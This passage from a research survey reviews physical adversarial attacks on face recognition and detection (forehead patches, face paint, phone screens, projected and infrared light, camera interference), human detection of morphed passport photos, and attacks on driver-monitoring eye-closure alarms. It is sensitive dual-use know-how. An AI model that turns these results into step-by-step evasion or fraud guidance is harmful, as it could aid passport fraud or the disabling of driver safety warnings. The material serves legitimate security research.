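| Optimised patch | 80.7% | 86.4% | 98.9% |

The optimised pattern clearly matters for ArcFace. On FaceNet, pasting in a stranger's forehead has most of the same effect without any optimisation, so the patch's transfer to that model, at 86.4%, is less impressive than it looks.

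In the physical test, ten people wore the printed patch in 60-second videos, indoors and in daylight. They walked towards the camera while turning their heads by up to 15 degrees. The researchers added ten reference photos of each participant to LFW and CelebA, then compared the video frames with both collections. ArcFace misidentified the wearer in 63% to 72% of frames, and FaceNet did so in 92% to 99%.

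The physical test had no bare faces or plain patches for comparison, so some of the FaceNet errors may come from the video or from covering the forehead. The ArcFace result is more convincing because the plain rectangle had little effect on that model in the digital test, but nobody measured how often ArcFace misidentified the same people without a patch.

Most of the patch's effect came from the strip just above the eyebrows. In digital tests, removing the patch's lower edge almost eliminated the effect, while trimming the top made little difference. AdvHat also worked best low on the forehead, and its stickers developed shapes that looked like raised eyebrows. The digital attack AdvFaces had also concentrated on the eyebrows, eyes and nose.

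### Make-up and face paint

Wang and colleagues describe several make-up attacks. In one, Guetta and colleagues used a substitute model to find the parts of a face that mattered most for recognition, then had a make-up artist apply ordinary cosmetics there so that the wearer would avoid recognition. ImU, from 2023, is designed for impersonation and can work with or without access to the model's internals. It needs photos of both the attacker and the person being impersonated, and a new calculation for each pair.

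*Adversarial Camouflage* tested a single face-paint pattern that anyone could use to avoid being recognised, which made it easier to share. The researchers limited the designs to broad stripes and chevrons that an ordinary person can paint, and adjusted their width, angle and colours using the gradients of one recogniser. They tested the patterns on that recogniser and nine others. Painting took 5 to 10 minutes per face.

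Twenty people took part, giving 1,120 photos in five poses and at two distances. Each person was photographed with a bare face, a random pattern and two optimised patterns. The table gives the share of comparisons that the recognisers got right:

| Recogniser | Bare face | Random pattern | Best chevrons | Best stripes in restricted colours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FaceNet (VGGFace2) | 99.5% | 90.8% | 48.7% | 62.3% |
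| FaceNet (CASIA-WebFace) | 98.6% | 90.0% | 55.3% | 62.1% |
| IResNet50 | 99.4% | 95.7% | 80.1% | 82.9% |
| IResNet100 | 100.0% | 98.4% | 95.0% | 95.5% |
| TransFace | 100.0% | 97.1% | 90.7% | 91.2% |
| Average of all ten | 99.5% | 94.9% | 80.2% | 82.8% |

With the random pattern, accuracy fell by 4.6 points, about a quarter of the 19.3 points lost with the chevrons. That part of the loss comes from having paint on the face at all, and the rest is due to the choice of pattern. The effect varies greatly between models. The two FaceNet models, based on a 2015 design, failed about half the time, while four of the ten recognisers remained at least 94% accurate.

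The attack was much weaker on real faces than in simulation. Average accuracy was 80.2% on real faces, but fell to 26.2% when the researchers used an image generator to paint the same chevrons onto LFW photos. Careless painting is probably not the main reason for the gap, because in a separate digital check, small changes to the chevrons' colours, widths and angles usually changed accuracy by less than one percentage point.

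The photos probably explain more of the gap. The researchers took all of each person's photos on the same day, in even lighting and at high quality, so two bare-faced photos of one person were very similar. The paint lowered the scores noticeably, but often not below the threshold. Some participants' phones would not unlock while they wore the paint, perhaps because phones use a stricter threshold.

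### Masks and a phone screen

Wang and colleagues think masks suit dodging better than impersonation, since they hide the nose and mouth and leave the attacker fewer features to imitate. Adversarial Mask, a well-known dodging design, is a fabric mask printed with a single pattern for any wearer. According to Kaznacheev and colleagues, it reduced re-identification on closed-circuit television to 3.34%. SASMask is designed for impersonation and hides its calculated pattern within an ordinary decorative style. *Adversarial Camouflage* notes that the three-dimensional mask AT3D needs specialised printing and a precise fit.

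Leonenkova, Shumitskaya and colleagues (2026), in *From Pixels to Reality*, replaced the printed object with a phone. The attacker holds the phone near their mouth, and its screen shows a pattern meant to stop the camera from recognising them. The researchers calculated the pattern from photos of the attacker, using ArcFace, CosFace and MagFace as substitute models, with no access to the target. The target was a commercial face recognition camera that returned its own decisions, so the test covered the camera's optics, processing and recogniser together.

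Five volunteers each tried five patterns five times, giving 125 trials per method. The new attack succeeded in 56% of trials with the smoothness penalty and 48% without it, while three earlier attacks succeeded in 24% to 28% of trials. The camera still detected a face during the attack, so the phone had not simply hidden the face.

Leonenkova and colleagues argue that the smoothness penalty is less necessary when a bright screen displays the pattern, because the pattern is not printed. Their results give little support for dropping the penalty. The version with the penalty did better on camera, though by only 10 trials out of 125 in a test with five people. The camera's lens and processing may blur fine detail even when a screen shows it perfectly.

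The comparison with three earlier attacks also favours the phone design. One of them, Adversarial Mask, was designed for cloth across the lower face, but the researchers displayed its pattern on a small screen. They say that a blank screen or random pattern does not defeat the camera, but they give no success rates for those controls.

### Projected light

A projector can change the pattern on a face without printing or painting it. *Adversarial Light Projection Attacks on Face Recognition Systems*, an early feasibility study, used an ordinary webcam and projector to attack in real time. In their survey, Wang and colleagues list this attack as effective both with and without access to the recogniser's internals. They also include attacks that use rapidly flickering light, which can leave bands in an image because many cameras record one row at a time.

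Recent projector work has focused on impersonation. Liu, Wei and colleagues (2025) argue in *ProjAttacker* that realistic masks are hard to make and to swap between targets, and that they often fail checks for a live person because they cover the face. A projector leaves the real face visible and can switch from one target to another. *ProjAttacker* also simulates the camera's image processing so that the projected pattern still works after the camera has adjusted it.

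*Device-aware Optical Adversarial Attack for a Portable Projector* (2025) found that similarity scores fell by an average of only 14% between the digital and physical versions of this kind of attack, in tests that included commercial systems. The loss was much larger for face paint, but the two figures measure different things. A 14% fall in similarity can make the attack fail completely if the digital score was only just above the match threshold.

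Projectors are also awkward to use, because the attacker has to aim one at their own face while standing in front of the camera, and the light must be bright enough to show up in daylight or room lighting. An unattended door at night would be a much easier target than a busy street.

### Infrared ink and light

Many cameras can record near-infrared light, which people cannot see. Early attackers put infrared lamps on hats or visors, but Wang and colleagues note that infrared filters in cameras block much of this light. A recogniser that needs infrared to work in the dark cannot use such a filter as a defence.

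Xie, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Human-Imperceptible Physical Adversarial Attack for NIR Face Recognition Models*, attacked face recognition systems that use near-infrared cameras. They used an ink that is transparent, so people can hardly see it, but absorbs infrared light, so it appears dark to the camera. They chose the shapes and positions of four ink marks with a search that used only the recogniser's labels and scores. The goal was dodging, and an attack counted as successful if the wearer was no longer the recogniser's first choice.

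The researchers recorded a 35-second video at 10 frames a second while the wearer changed pose. Averaged over four recognisers, the attack succeeded in 82% of frames, compared with 64% for printed glasses designed for infrared cameras and 46% for randomly placed ink. Results varied widely between recognisers, with random ink fooling one in 91% of frames and another in only 14%.

The most useful result from Xie and colleagues is that, in their test, optimising the ink marks brought no overall benefit unless the simulation represented the material properly. They modelled how skin and ink reflect infrared light from different angles, then repeated the design without that model, treating the ink as completely black. Average success fell from about 82% to 45%, almost the same as for random ink.

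Xie and colleagues also report a physical test of impersonation, but their results show only that the recognisers became less confident of the wearer's real identity, not how often the chosen target ranked first. In *Targeted Physical Evasion Attacks in the Near-Infrared Domain*, Zimmer, Lachnit and colleagues (2026) observe that almost all earlier infrared attacks could cause a wrong answer but not a chosen one. Their method can produce chosen errors, but they tested it on traffic signs, and it is still unknown whether it would work on a moving face. This matters for driver monitoring systems, which often use infrared cameras.

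### Interference with the camera itself

Fitzsimmons and Czajka (2026), in *Intentional Electromagnetic Interference Attacks on Facial Recognition*, disturbed the camera's electronics rather than altering the face. They used radio equipment next to an unmodified Samsung phone to produce coloured vertical lines in the phone's pictures. They did not optimise the interference against any recogniser, so the attack is closer to jamming than to the other attacks in this section.

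In one experiment, researchers used a transmitter to interfere with a phone's camera while it recorded photos of 50 people shown on a laptop screen. They then tested seven face matchers, one of them commercial, and the share of missed matches rose to as much as 100%. The interference could therefore lock out a phone's owner or stop a camera from recognising someone, but missed matches alone do not show that it could let a stranger in. The transmitter had to be within about 3 cm of the phone, which would be difficult to achieve with a surveillance camera on a wall.

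### Hiding a face from the detector

Some attacks target the detector, the first step in the system. If it finds no face, the recogniser has nothing to compare, so the attack does not depend on who is in the gallery. Such an attack can help someone avoid surveillance or unwanted data collection, but not get through a door locked by face recognition, which normally stays shut when the system detects no face.

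In 2019, Kaziakhmedov and colleagues used expectation over transformation to design printed patches against MTCNN, a widely used face detector. The attack required access to MTCNN's internals, and the patches were specific to that detector. In *Got My “Invisibility” Patch* (2025), Ma, Jiang and colleagues designed patches for both cheeks that should work on detectors the attacker has never examined.

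Ma and colleagues used heat maps, which show the parts of a picture that most affect a detector's confidence that it contains a face. On an ordinary photo, the hottest area is the face. They averaged the maps from three public detectors and adjusted the patches to make the combined map as even as possible. They also included the smoothness penalty. At 60 cm, using two detectors instead of one raised the success rate by 40%, and adding the third raised it by another 12%.

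The study had 17 participants and tested four phones, a laptop, a surveillance camera and commercial apps. The researchers report that all of them detected bare faces and faces with random patches but missed faces with calculated patches. When the detector missed a face, a payment app reported that it detected nobody, and the surveillance camera's temperature sensor stopped working. The evidence for the commercial devices is mainly example pictures, with no success rate for each device.

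The clearest measurements come from tests on research detectors. With 200 photos at each distance, the attack reached a success rate of 97.5% at 60 cm. The researchers also filmed a wearer and counted the frames in which one detector found the face:

| Video | Frames | Frames with the face detected |
|---|---|---|
| No patches, 30 to 90 cm | 647 | 647 (100%) |
| Patches, 30 cm | 575 | 3 (0.5%) |
| Patches, 60 cm | 645 | 11 (1.7%) |
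| Patches, 90 cm | 352 | 19 (5.4%) |

The patches worked extremely well at these distances, but detections increased about tenfold as the distance rose from 30 to 90 cm. In a separate test in good light, six newer detectors also gave faces higher confidence scores at 90 cm than at 60 cm. The camera records less detail of the pattern from further away, and some detectors shrink the image before analysing it. Surveillance cameras usually film people from several metres away, well beyond the range of these tests.

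Even a low detection rate may be enough for a surveillance system. In the 90 cm video, the recogniser would have received 19 pictures of the face, and one good match could raise an alert. The patches would cover part of the face in those pictures, so some matches might fail, but the study did not test recognition after detection.

Smaller patches quickly lost their effect, and colour patches worked less well than black-and-white ones, especially in poor light. Kaznacheev and colleagues also found that allowing colour weakened their forehead patch, even in digital tests. Black-and-white patterns are less affected by changes in lighting, and a search with fewer colours may find a good pattern more easily.

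### From the laboratory to the street

The main recent trials differ in how much access the attacker needed and in what the researchers compared the attack with:

| Trial | Design | Access to the target | People | Physical comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kaznacheev and colleagues | Forehead patch | Scores from ArcFace, none for FaceNet | 10 | None |
| *Adversarial Camouflage* | Face paint | Internals of one model, none for the others | 20 | Bare face and random paint |
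| Leonenkova and colleagues | Phone screen | None | 5 | Blank and random screens, without rates |
| Xie and colleagues | Infrared ink | Labels and scores | Not stated | Random ink and printed glasses |
| Ma and colleagues | Cheek patches | None | 17 | Bare face and random patches |

All five trials measured dodging or hiding a face, so they give little evidence of whether a stranger could impersonate a chosen person at a door. The trials also had few participants. An attack that worked on all ten people in a trial could still fail on up to about a quarter of the population, using the usual 95% confidence limit. Thousands of video frames do not make up for this, because frames of the same person in the same room are not independent tests.

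The participants also cooperated by holding a phone in the right place, keeping their heads within a set range or standing less than a metre from the lens. Leonenkova and colleagues tested a complete commercial recognition camera, but none of the five trials followed people through a network of cameras connected to a watchlist. Each extra camera gives the system another chance to recognise the wearer. If a wearer had an 80% chance of evading each of five cameras, and the results were independent, they would evade all five only about a third of the time.

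Laboratory conditions can also make an attack look weaker than it would be in real surveillance. The bare-face photos in *Adversarial Camouflage* were sharp, evenly lit and taken on the same day, so they matched each other easily. A watchlist photo may be several years old, and the camera may capture only a blurred face turned to one side. The similarity score for that pair would start much closer to the match threshold, so even a weak pattern might prevent a match.

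## Studies of what people see in adversarial faces

People often work alongside face software. At automated border gates, for example, human operators can overrule the system, according to *Use-inspired basic research on individual differences in face identification*. Whether they would catch an attack depends on what the altered face looks like to them. Researchers have thoroughly tested how people see morphed passport photos and pictures of animals and objects with calculated noise added, but have done hardly any tests using faces with such noise.

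### An attack on age groups

Liao (2018), in *Simultaneous Adversarial Training*, attacked two networks that sort faces into eight age groups, from 0–2 to 60 and over. The photos came from Adience, which holds 26,580 images of 2,284 people. The attack is a version of the fast gradient sign method with a random first step:

x′ = x + α · sign(r)

x_adv = x′ + (ε − α) · sign(∇J(x′, y))

Here r holds one random number per pixel value, y is the correct age group, J is the loss, and α is half of ε. The random step moves the image a short distance before the attack measures the slope, because the loss can be uneven very close to the original photo and a slope measured there may point in a poor direction.

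With ε = 16/256, every pixel value first moves up or down by 8 levels at random, then by another 8 levels in the direction that raises the loss. The two moves either cancel or add up. About half of the values therefore end where they began, and the rest move by the full 16 levels, all in the direction that hurts the network. Accuracy fell steeply even with much weaker noise:

| Network | No attack | ε = 4/256 | ε = 8/256 | ε = 16/256 | ε = 32/256 |
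|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-Face | 59.08% | 21.8% | 10.65% | 8.79% | 4.29% |
| VGG16-Face | 56.73% | 12.13% | 6.97% | 4.30% | 3.95% |

At 16/256, both networks did worse than random guessing, which would be right 12.5% of the time with eight groups. Most of the errors were also large. ResNet-Face chose the correct group or a neighbouring one for only 26.3% of the photos, and VGG16-Face for 13.9%. The attack had full access to both networks.

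Liao also noticed that heavy noise seemed to change how old some people looked. In one of the paper's four pairs of clean and altered photos, the network's prediction for a child changed from the 0–2 group to the oldest group at ε = 64/256, and the altered face looked older to Liao too. In another, the prediction for an adult changed from the 25–32 group to the 4–6 group at ε = 32/256, and the altered face looked younger to Liao. Liao doesn't report this effect for the other two pairs, which had less noise.

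This is Liao's own impression of two displayed pairs, and Liao knew what the network had answered. No panel of viewers judged them. Noise of 64 levels covers a quarter of the brightness scale, and at that strength any pattern might make a baby's smooth skin look rough. A fair test would also show people the same noise turned upside down, without telling them which version was which.

### Images shown for a fraction of a second

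Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, ran that kind of test on 38 people, using photos of cats and dogs, spiders and snakes, or broccoli and cabbage instead of faces. They calculated the noise to fool ten networks at once, after adding a layer to each network that imitates the eye by blurring the outer parts of the picture. The noise changed pixel values by 32 levels, enough for people to notice on the screen.

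Participants saw each photo for 63 or 71 milliseconds, followed by a series of random black-and-white patterns, and then chose between two answers, such as "cat" and "dog". Many of them did more than one of the three tasks, which gave 91 sets of results. In 61 of these, people were less accurate with the calculated noise than with the same noise turned upside down. Both versions were equally strong, so a general loss of picture quality cannot easily explain the difference.

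In another test, both of the answers offered were wrong. For example, people might see an aeroplane with noise that pushed networks towards "dog", then have to choose between "cat" and "dog". In all three tasks, people chose the answer that matched the noise's target more often than chance, so the noise steered their answers as well as making the pictures harder to recognise.

Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023), in *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, describe an experiment with the same design and number of participants. They estimate that the calculated noise raised the error rate by 4 to 9 percentage points compared with the flipped noise. They also gave the cat-and-dog task with no time limit to about 50 other people, who misclassified 13.5% of images with calculated noise and 8.9% with flipped noise. Veerabadran and colleagues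 accept that noise this strong may partly hide the features that distinguish a cat from a dog.

A real check of a passport or a camera alert lasts much longer than 71 milliseconds. Elsayed and colleagues say that their images generally did not fool people who had unlimited time to look, although the researchers tested this much less formally than they tested brief viewing.

### Longer viewing and weaker noise

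Veerabadran and colleagues then looked for smaller effects in three experiments, each with about 390 people and no time limit. Participants saw two copies of the same photo with different noise, limited to between 2 and 16 levels, and picked the one that looked more like a named thing. For example, they could be asked which of two copies of an omelette photo looked more like a cat. Because the copies differed only in their noise, even a slight influence from it could affect the choice.

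If the noise had no effect, people would have picked the copy favoured by the networks half the time. They picked it 3 to 5 percentage points more often in one experiment, and 5 to 7 points more often in the other two. In the last experiment, the noise pushed one copy towards one wrong answer and the other towards a different one. People's choices changed with the question, so they were not just picking the clearer picture. With noise of only 2 levels, they chose the expected copy 52% of the time, compared with 85.3% for a network not used to make the noise.

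When people had to say what a single image showed, they made few errors even at 16 levels. So noise of this strength can sway a choice between two nearly identical pictures without changing what people think they show. Liao's networks were wrong on more than 90% of faces at the same strength. Because age is a matter of degree, faint noise might still shift a viewer's estimate by a year or two, but these experiments did not test that.

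Researchers disagree about how similarly people and networks interpret adversarial images. In *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, people could often anticipate which labels a network would give to images designed to fool it. *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* found only weak agreement between people and networks, which fell to near chance when the researchers controlled the choice of images and possible answers. Participants seemed to be making educated guesses from features such as colour. The paired photos allow fewer such guesses, but the effect they revealed was small.

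Veerabadran and colleagues review only one experiment that altered faces. In 2020, Yuan and colleagues trained a network to imitate the nerve cells that respond to faces in macaque monkeys, then used it to shift images towards a chosen category, for example to make a human face register as a monkey's. Both people and monkeys responded as the network predicted. But the changes were easy to see, so the result supports Liao's impression of heavily altered faces more than any claim about faint noise.

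### Recognisable features in the noise

One reason noise might influence people is that it can contain parts of real objects. Menn, Feng and colleagues (2023), in *Investigating Human-Identifiable Features Hidden in Adversarial Perturbations*, attacked 200 photos of animals and objects. For each photo, they calculated noise against 270 networks, using ten slightly different copies for each network. They then averaged the 2,700 results, which keeps what the networks have in common and cancels much of the rest.

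The researchers then showed people the averaged noise by itself, strengthened to make it visible. Twelve people judged each quarter of the images, choosing from 20 names. After the highest and lowest scores in each group were dropped, they identified the object in the original photo 80.7% of the time, compared with 5% for guessing. Noise from a single network looked like static, and a network used to classify the object from that noise did no better than chance.

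When the attacker wanted any wrong answer, the noise resembled a negative of the original object and reduced the contrast of its main features. When the attacker wanted a particular wrong answer, the noise added features of that answer. For example, an image of a Siamese cat altered to be classified as "tiger" gained orange fur and stronger stripes.

The same process might fade wrinkles on an old face or add them to a young one, which would fit what Liao saw. But Menn and colleagues did not test faces, and in their study, attacking one network at a time, as Liao did, produced noise with no visible features. Their participants also saw the noise by itself, with its contrast increased, so the 80.7% result does not show that anyone would misjudge a photo containing it.

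An attacker who doesn't know the target system has a reason to average the noise from many networks. At a strength of about 5 levels, noise from a single network lowered the accuracy of four test networks from 81.8% to 63.3%, while averaged noise lowered it to 13.2%. The attacks that transfer best may therefore also contain the most features people could recognise.

### Restored faces that look older

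Software that sharpens blurred faces can turn barely noticeable noise into clearly visible wrinkles. In *The Perception-Robustness Tradeoff in Deterministic Image Restoration*, Ohayon, Michaeli and Elad (2024) attacked GFPGAN, a face-restoration network. They shrank 1,000 celebrity photos to 32 by 32 pixels, added random noise, and had GFPGAN enlarge them to 512 by 512. The attack made hard-to-see changes to the small images to make an age classifier place the restored faces in its oldest group, 70 and over.

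A different age estimator gave the restored faces an average age of 32.3 without the attack and 38.8 with it. The original photos averaged 32.7. Some of the attacked faces had wrinkles. A similar attack on gender raised the share of restored faces classified as female from 63.3% to 72.2%, and make-up and jewellery appeared in some of them. Software made all these estimates, so the study does not show how much older the faces would look to people. But the wrinkles were part of a realistic face, with no visible noise to make a viewer suspicious.

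Ohayon and colleagues prove that realistic restoration is bound to be unstable in this way. A picture of 32 by 32 pixels could show many different faces, and a restorer that always gives the same output for the same input has to choose one. To produce the full variety of real faces, it must switch between quite different ones when the input changes only slightly. Their theorem is

K ≥ m₁ / √W − m₂

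where K is the most that the output can change for each unit of change in the input. W measures how far pairs of restored and blurred images differ, statistically, from pairs of real and blurred images, and m₁ and m₂ are positive constants. As the restored faces become more realistic and more faithful to the blurred picture, W approaches zero and K grows without limit.

The attack on gender failed against a second network, RRDB, which was trained to produce blurrier faces. The share of its faces classified as female fell slightly, from 59.1% to 56.9%. The attack on age still raised the average estimated age of its faces from 30.0 to 33.9 years, so less realistic restoration reduced the problem but did not remove it.

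This matters for surveillance footage because investigators may want to enhance a small, blurred face before searching for it or showing it to witnesses. The attacker would have to alter the image file after the camera recorded it, which is easier for someone with access to the storage system than for a passer-by. The instability is a problem even without an attacker. The researchers found tiny changes to a single blurred picture that made GFPGAN produce faces of different genders and with different hair. They searched for those changes deliberately, so ordinary camera noise may have less effect. But a restored face is still only one of many that fit the footage, so investigators need to keep the original frame.

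### Morphs accepted by people and software

The best measurements of how well people detect altered faces come from studies of morphs. Unlike the other attacks, a morph does not have to be calculated against a network. It works because it resembles both of the people whose faces it combines. These studies therefore show whether viewers notice a manipulated face, but not whether calculated noise would mislead them.

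People make many mistakes when matching unfamiliar faces, even when nobody has altered the photo. In *Passport Officers' Errors in Face Matching*, White, Kemp and colleagues (2014) asked passport officers to compare photos with people standing in front of them. The officers accepted 14% of the photos that showed somebody else. Students did equally well, and officers with more experience or training were no more accurate.

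In *Face morphing attacks*, Kramer, Mireku and colleagues (2019) tested morphs in a similar way. They retouched the images to remove traces of the blending, then sent 47 students onto a university campus, each with three passport-sized photos. The photos showed the student, a similar-looking person, and a morph of the two. The students approached 1,410 strangers and showed each one a single photo, asking "Is the image a photo of me?"

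The strangers accepted 83% of the genuine photos, 49% of the morphs and 16% of the photos of somebody else, so a morph made a false identity about three times as likely to pass. When the researchers asked for any reason to reject the photo as identification, only 15 of the 470 people who had seen a morph mentioned manipulation. Acceptance varied from 0% to 100% between students, and most morphs worked better for one of the two people blended. A criminal who can choose a partner and try several blends could therefore get a morph accepted much more often than the average suggests.

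The strangers then read some advice on spotting morphs. With the photo still in front of them, 64% of those looking at a morph identified it as one, but 36% of those looking at a genuine photo also called it a morph. If one passport application in 1,000 contained a morph, officers with these error rates would flag about 560 genuine photos for every morph they caught.

### Trained officers and training

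In *Analyzing Human Observer Ability in Morphing Attack Detection*, Godage, Løvåsdal and colleagues (2022) tested officials from more than 40 countries, most of whom worked for governments. They also retouched their morphs, and a commercial face recogniser gave the morphs high match scores against photos from a border gate. In one test, officials compared each suspect photo with a trusted photo from the gate. In the other, they had only the suspect photo, as they would when handling a first passport application. The table combines their results with those from a screen test by Kramer and colleagues. Guessing would give 50%.

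| Viewers | Study | With a trusted photo | Without one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 members of the public, no advice | Kramer and colleagues | – | 53.7% |
| 20 members of the public, with advice | Kramer and colleagues | – | 57.1% |
| 103 students | Godage and colleagues | 56.9% | – |
| All officials (469 with, 410 without) | Godage and colleagues | 64.1% | 59.0% |
| Border guards (30 with, 26 without) | Godage and colleagues | 64.7% | 55.2% |
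| Face comparison experts (44 with, 39 without) | Godage and colleagues | 72.6% | 64.6% |

Officials did somewhat better than students, and specialists in comparing faces did best. Individual scores with a trusted photo ranged from about 20% to 99.5%. The border guards' two averages may be wrong, because they are identical to those for a miscellaneous group of officials, which suggests a copying error in one of the rows. Four automatic morph detectors were more accurate than the officials.

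Long training in comparing faces or examining documents made no clear difference. Among officials judging a single photo, those with more than five years of training in face comparison averaged 56.9%, and those with none averaged 58.0%. Godage and colleagues knew of no comprehensive training programme for detecting morphs, so most of these officials had probably spent little of their training on them.

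Specific training can help people spot crude morphs. In *Detecting morphed passport photos*, Robertson, Mungall and colleagues (2018) showed 80 people sets of ten faces, half of them morphs. On average, participants found 48% of the morphs at first. Those who received written advice improved to 71%, and those who also practised with feedback reached 79%. False alarms fell from about 25% to 7%. But these morphs had ghostly outlines of a second face or hairline, and the written advice was to look for them.

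Kramer and colleagues repeated the procedure with retouched morphs, changed the advice to suit them, and found no improvement. During practice, participants chose the morph from a pair only 51% of the time, compared with 89% in the earlier study. The earlier training had most likely taught people to spot editing mistakes, which a careful forger can remove.

The survey *Face Morphing Attack Generation & Detection* (2020) concludes, more optimistically, that skilled and unskilled viewers both fail badly but considerable training can help. A study by Zhang and colleagues, summarised by Godage and colleagues, offers some support. In it, 14 people very familiar with morphs detected them with 97% accuracy from single images, compared with 79% for 42 inexperienced viewers. The inexperienced viewers' high score suggests that those morphs were easier to detect. Still, knowing morphs well may help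 more than years of checking documents.

Knowing that morphs exist also helps people detect them. Robertson and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which people compared a passport photo with a genuine one. People who hadn't been told about morphs accepted evenly blended ones as a match in 68% of trials. Another group, who had been warned and could answer "morph", accepted them in 21%. This experiment also used the crude morphs. In *Fraudulent ID using face morphs*, individual detection rates ranged from 14% to 100% even after a warning.

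### What a reviewer can still catch

A human reviewer may not notice the change an attack makes to a face, may notice it but think it innocent, or may come to believe something false about the person.

When the change is invisible, a reviewer sees an ordinary photo of the right person and can correct the software. This helps against impersonation if somebody compares the two faces before acting on a match, although people wrongly accept some strangers even without an attack. It does not help when someone evades an automatic watchlist camera, because the system raises no alert and nobody looks at the picture. An auditor looking through stored images would see nothing wrong either. They would have to run the software again on the exact file, and compression may have removed the noise, in which case nobody could reproduce the wrong decision.

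Make-up, patterned glasses and grain like that from a cheap camera are visible but seem innocent. The reviewer can often still recognise the person if enough of the face is showing, but has no reason to suspect an attack. Genuine photos often have small oddities too. In the campus experiment, people objected to lighting, smiles and headbands about as often in genuine photos as in morphs or photos of somebody else. Adversarial make-up, glasses and grain usually remain in stored images, but an auditor would have to pick them out from thousands of harmless beards and glasses. Comparing the outputs of several recognisers would be a better way to choose images to inspect. These changes may affect how old the person looks, but not their identity or true age.

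Morphs, convincingly restored faces and BoundStyle's largest edits can also mislead a human reviewer, who then confirms the software's mistake. After BoundStyle's largest edits, people recognised the same person in only a third of pairs. If a border gate and an officer each accepted half of all morphs, a quarter would get past both if their errors were unrelated, but half would if the same morphs fooled both. Adding a human check, as some laws require, may therefore give less protection than expected from their separate error rates.

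Such images also distort audits. Auditors who judge the stored pictures by eye will mark some of the software's wrong answers as correct, and the measured error rate will fall as the attacks become more convincing. Auditors need evidence from outside the picture, such as a date of birth, the original video frame or a photo taken by an official.

### When people make the same mistake

Elsayed and colleagues define an adversarial example as an input designed to cause a mistake, whether or not people make it too. They give the example of deciding whether a number is prime. People in a hurry often get this wrong, but the correct answer does not depend on what they think. A person's identity and true age don't depend on it either, so by this definition software can fail even when people looking at the same image give the same answer.

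The objection is stronger for apparent age, which noise might really change. But it would not justify the network's answer in Liao's example, which put a child of two or younger in the group aged 60 and over, because Liao said only that the face looked older. It also would not explain the results with weak noise. ResNet-Face was right on only 21.8% of photos at ε = 4/256, an eighth of the weakest noise at which Liao reported a change in apparent age.

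Mistakes that people and networks share need a different remedy. Training a network to ignore faint noise will not stop it from matching a morph to two people, because the morph resembles both. For passports, a more direct solution is for officials to photograph applicants themselves. Godage and colleagues note that authorities encourage this, but many countries still let applicants supply their own photos.

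## Experiments on driver monitoring

While a car is moving, no human reviewer checks the cabin camera's images to catch the driver monitoring system's mistakes. Researchers have attacked several of the models these systems use, but they did so using stored images, sensor recordings and a desktop webcam, not production systems or moving cars.

### From infrared frames to a warning

The light in a car can change within a second, for instance when the car enters or leaves a tunnel. *Improved facial recognition technologies inside cars*, from the Swiss research institute Idiap, recommends near-infrared sensors for this reason. In the test car described in Idiap's *VFPAD*, infrared lamps on the two front pillars lit the driver, and a camera on the steering column pointed up at the driver's face.

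Software finds the face in each frame and marks points around the eyes. One measure of eye closure is the eye aspect ratio, the height of the visible eye divided by its width, which drops as the lids close. Eyes differ in shape, so the warning system in *Comprehensive Measurement and Evidential Evaluation of Driver Drowsiness and Alertness Warning Systems* (2026) learns a separate threshold for each driver. Other systems use a classifier that labels the eyes as open or closed. To detect distraction, another network may estimate the vertical and horizontal angles of the driver's gaze.

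The system then has to turn thousands of frame-by-frame results into a decision. It can, for example, warn the driver when the share of time with closed eyes, known as PERCLOS, passes a limit. *Behavioral Research and Practical Models of Drivers' Attention* (2021), a review, explains that designers choose the length of the time window to balance sensitivity against delay. For distraction, a long window can also make a few dangerous glances harder to detect.

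The system in *Driver Safety Development* (2020) uses a simpler rule. It sounds an alarm when the eyes are closed in more than 12 successive images, and treats any shorter closure as a blink.

### Who might cause an error

The most likely attacker is the driver, who may find the warnings annoying or want to use a phone. Drivers can spend hours alone with the camera and test one trick after another. If a fake face works, they don't need to calculate adversarial noise, and some people have put model heads in front of Tesla's cabin cameras.

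An attacker other than the driver might tamper with the system to silence its warnings, or to set off so many false ones that the driver ignores them. This attacker needs access to the camera feed, the software or the training data.

Driver monitoring often runs into problems without an attacker. Sunglasses, for example, can hide the eyes completely. *Real-Time In-Cabin Driver Behavior Recognition on Low-Cost Edge Hardware* (2025), which describes a single-camera system tested in real vehicles, lists rapidly changing light and covered faces among the ordinary difficulties.

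Drowsiness is hard to judge even from a clear picture. In *In-the-wild Drowsiness Detection from Facial Expressions*, Joshi, Kyal and colleagues (2020) filmed night-shift workers while they drove, and human annotators sorted the videos into four levels of drowsiness. The best model scored 0.78 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A detector like that already misjudges some drowsy drivers, which makes an attacker's task easier.

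### How many frames an attack must change

The choice of alarm rule makes a large difference to an attacker. As an illustration, suppose a camera records 30 frames a second and the driver's eyes are closed for 20% of a minute:

30 × 60 × 0.20 = 360 closed frames

If the alarm goes off at 15%, or 270 frames, the attack must make the software label more than 90 of the closed frames, about a quarter, as open. Hiding a sleepier driver is harder. If the eyes are closed for half the minute, the attack must change the label on more than 630 of the 900 closed frames, or 70%.

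Suppose the alarm needs more than 12 closed frames in a row, which takes 13 frames, or 0.43 seconds at 30 frames per second. A two-second closure lasts 60 frames. Four false "open" labels, at frames 13, 26, 39 and 52, would keep every run too short to trigger the alarm.

An attacker can rarely choose the exact frames, but an attack that succeeds on random frames can still prevent alarms. If it hid each closed-eye frame with a probability of 20%, independently of the others, it would prevent the 15% alarm only about 1% of the time, but the alarm for a two-second closure about half the time. At a probability of 30%, it would prevent the 15% alarm about 98% of the time, so a small improvement in the attack can determine whether an alarm sounds.

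The rule for long closures is fragile even without an attacker. If its errors were independent, a classifier that is right 95% of the time would label 13 closed frames in a row correctly only 51% of the time. Ignoring isolated "open" frames can fix much of this. Real errors also tend to come in groups, so an attack that works at one head angle may hide a whole closure and then fail for the next minute.

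### Attacks on eye-closure classifiers

Alparslan and Kim (2021), in *Robust SleepNets*, attacked two small networks that label eyes as open or closed. One used greyscale eye images of 24 by 24 pixels, and the other used whole faces from a collection of amateur photos. The researchers trained each network twice, the second time with randomly rotated, shifted and zoomed copies of the images.

They used projected gradient descent, the fast gradient sign method and DeepFool, which treats the network as if it were linear and moves the image towards the nearest boundary between the two labels. They then added attacked images to the training data, a defence called adversarial training, and attacked the networks again. The table gives accuracy under attack before and after this training:

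| Network | No attack | Projected gradient descent | Fast gradient sign method | DeepFool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
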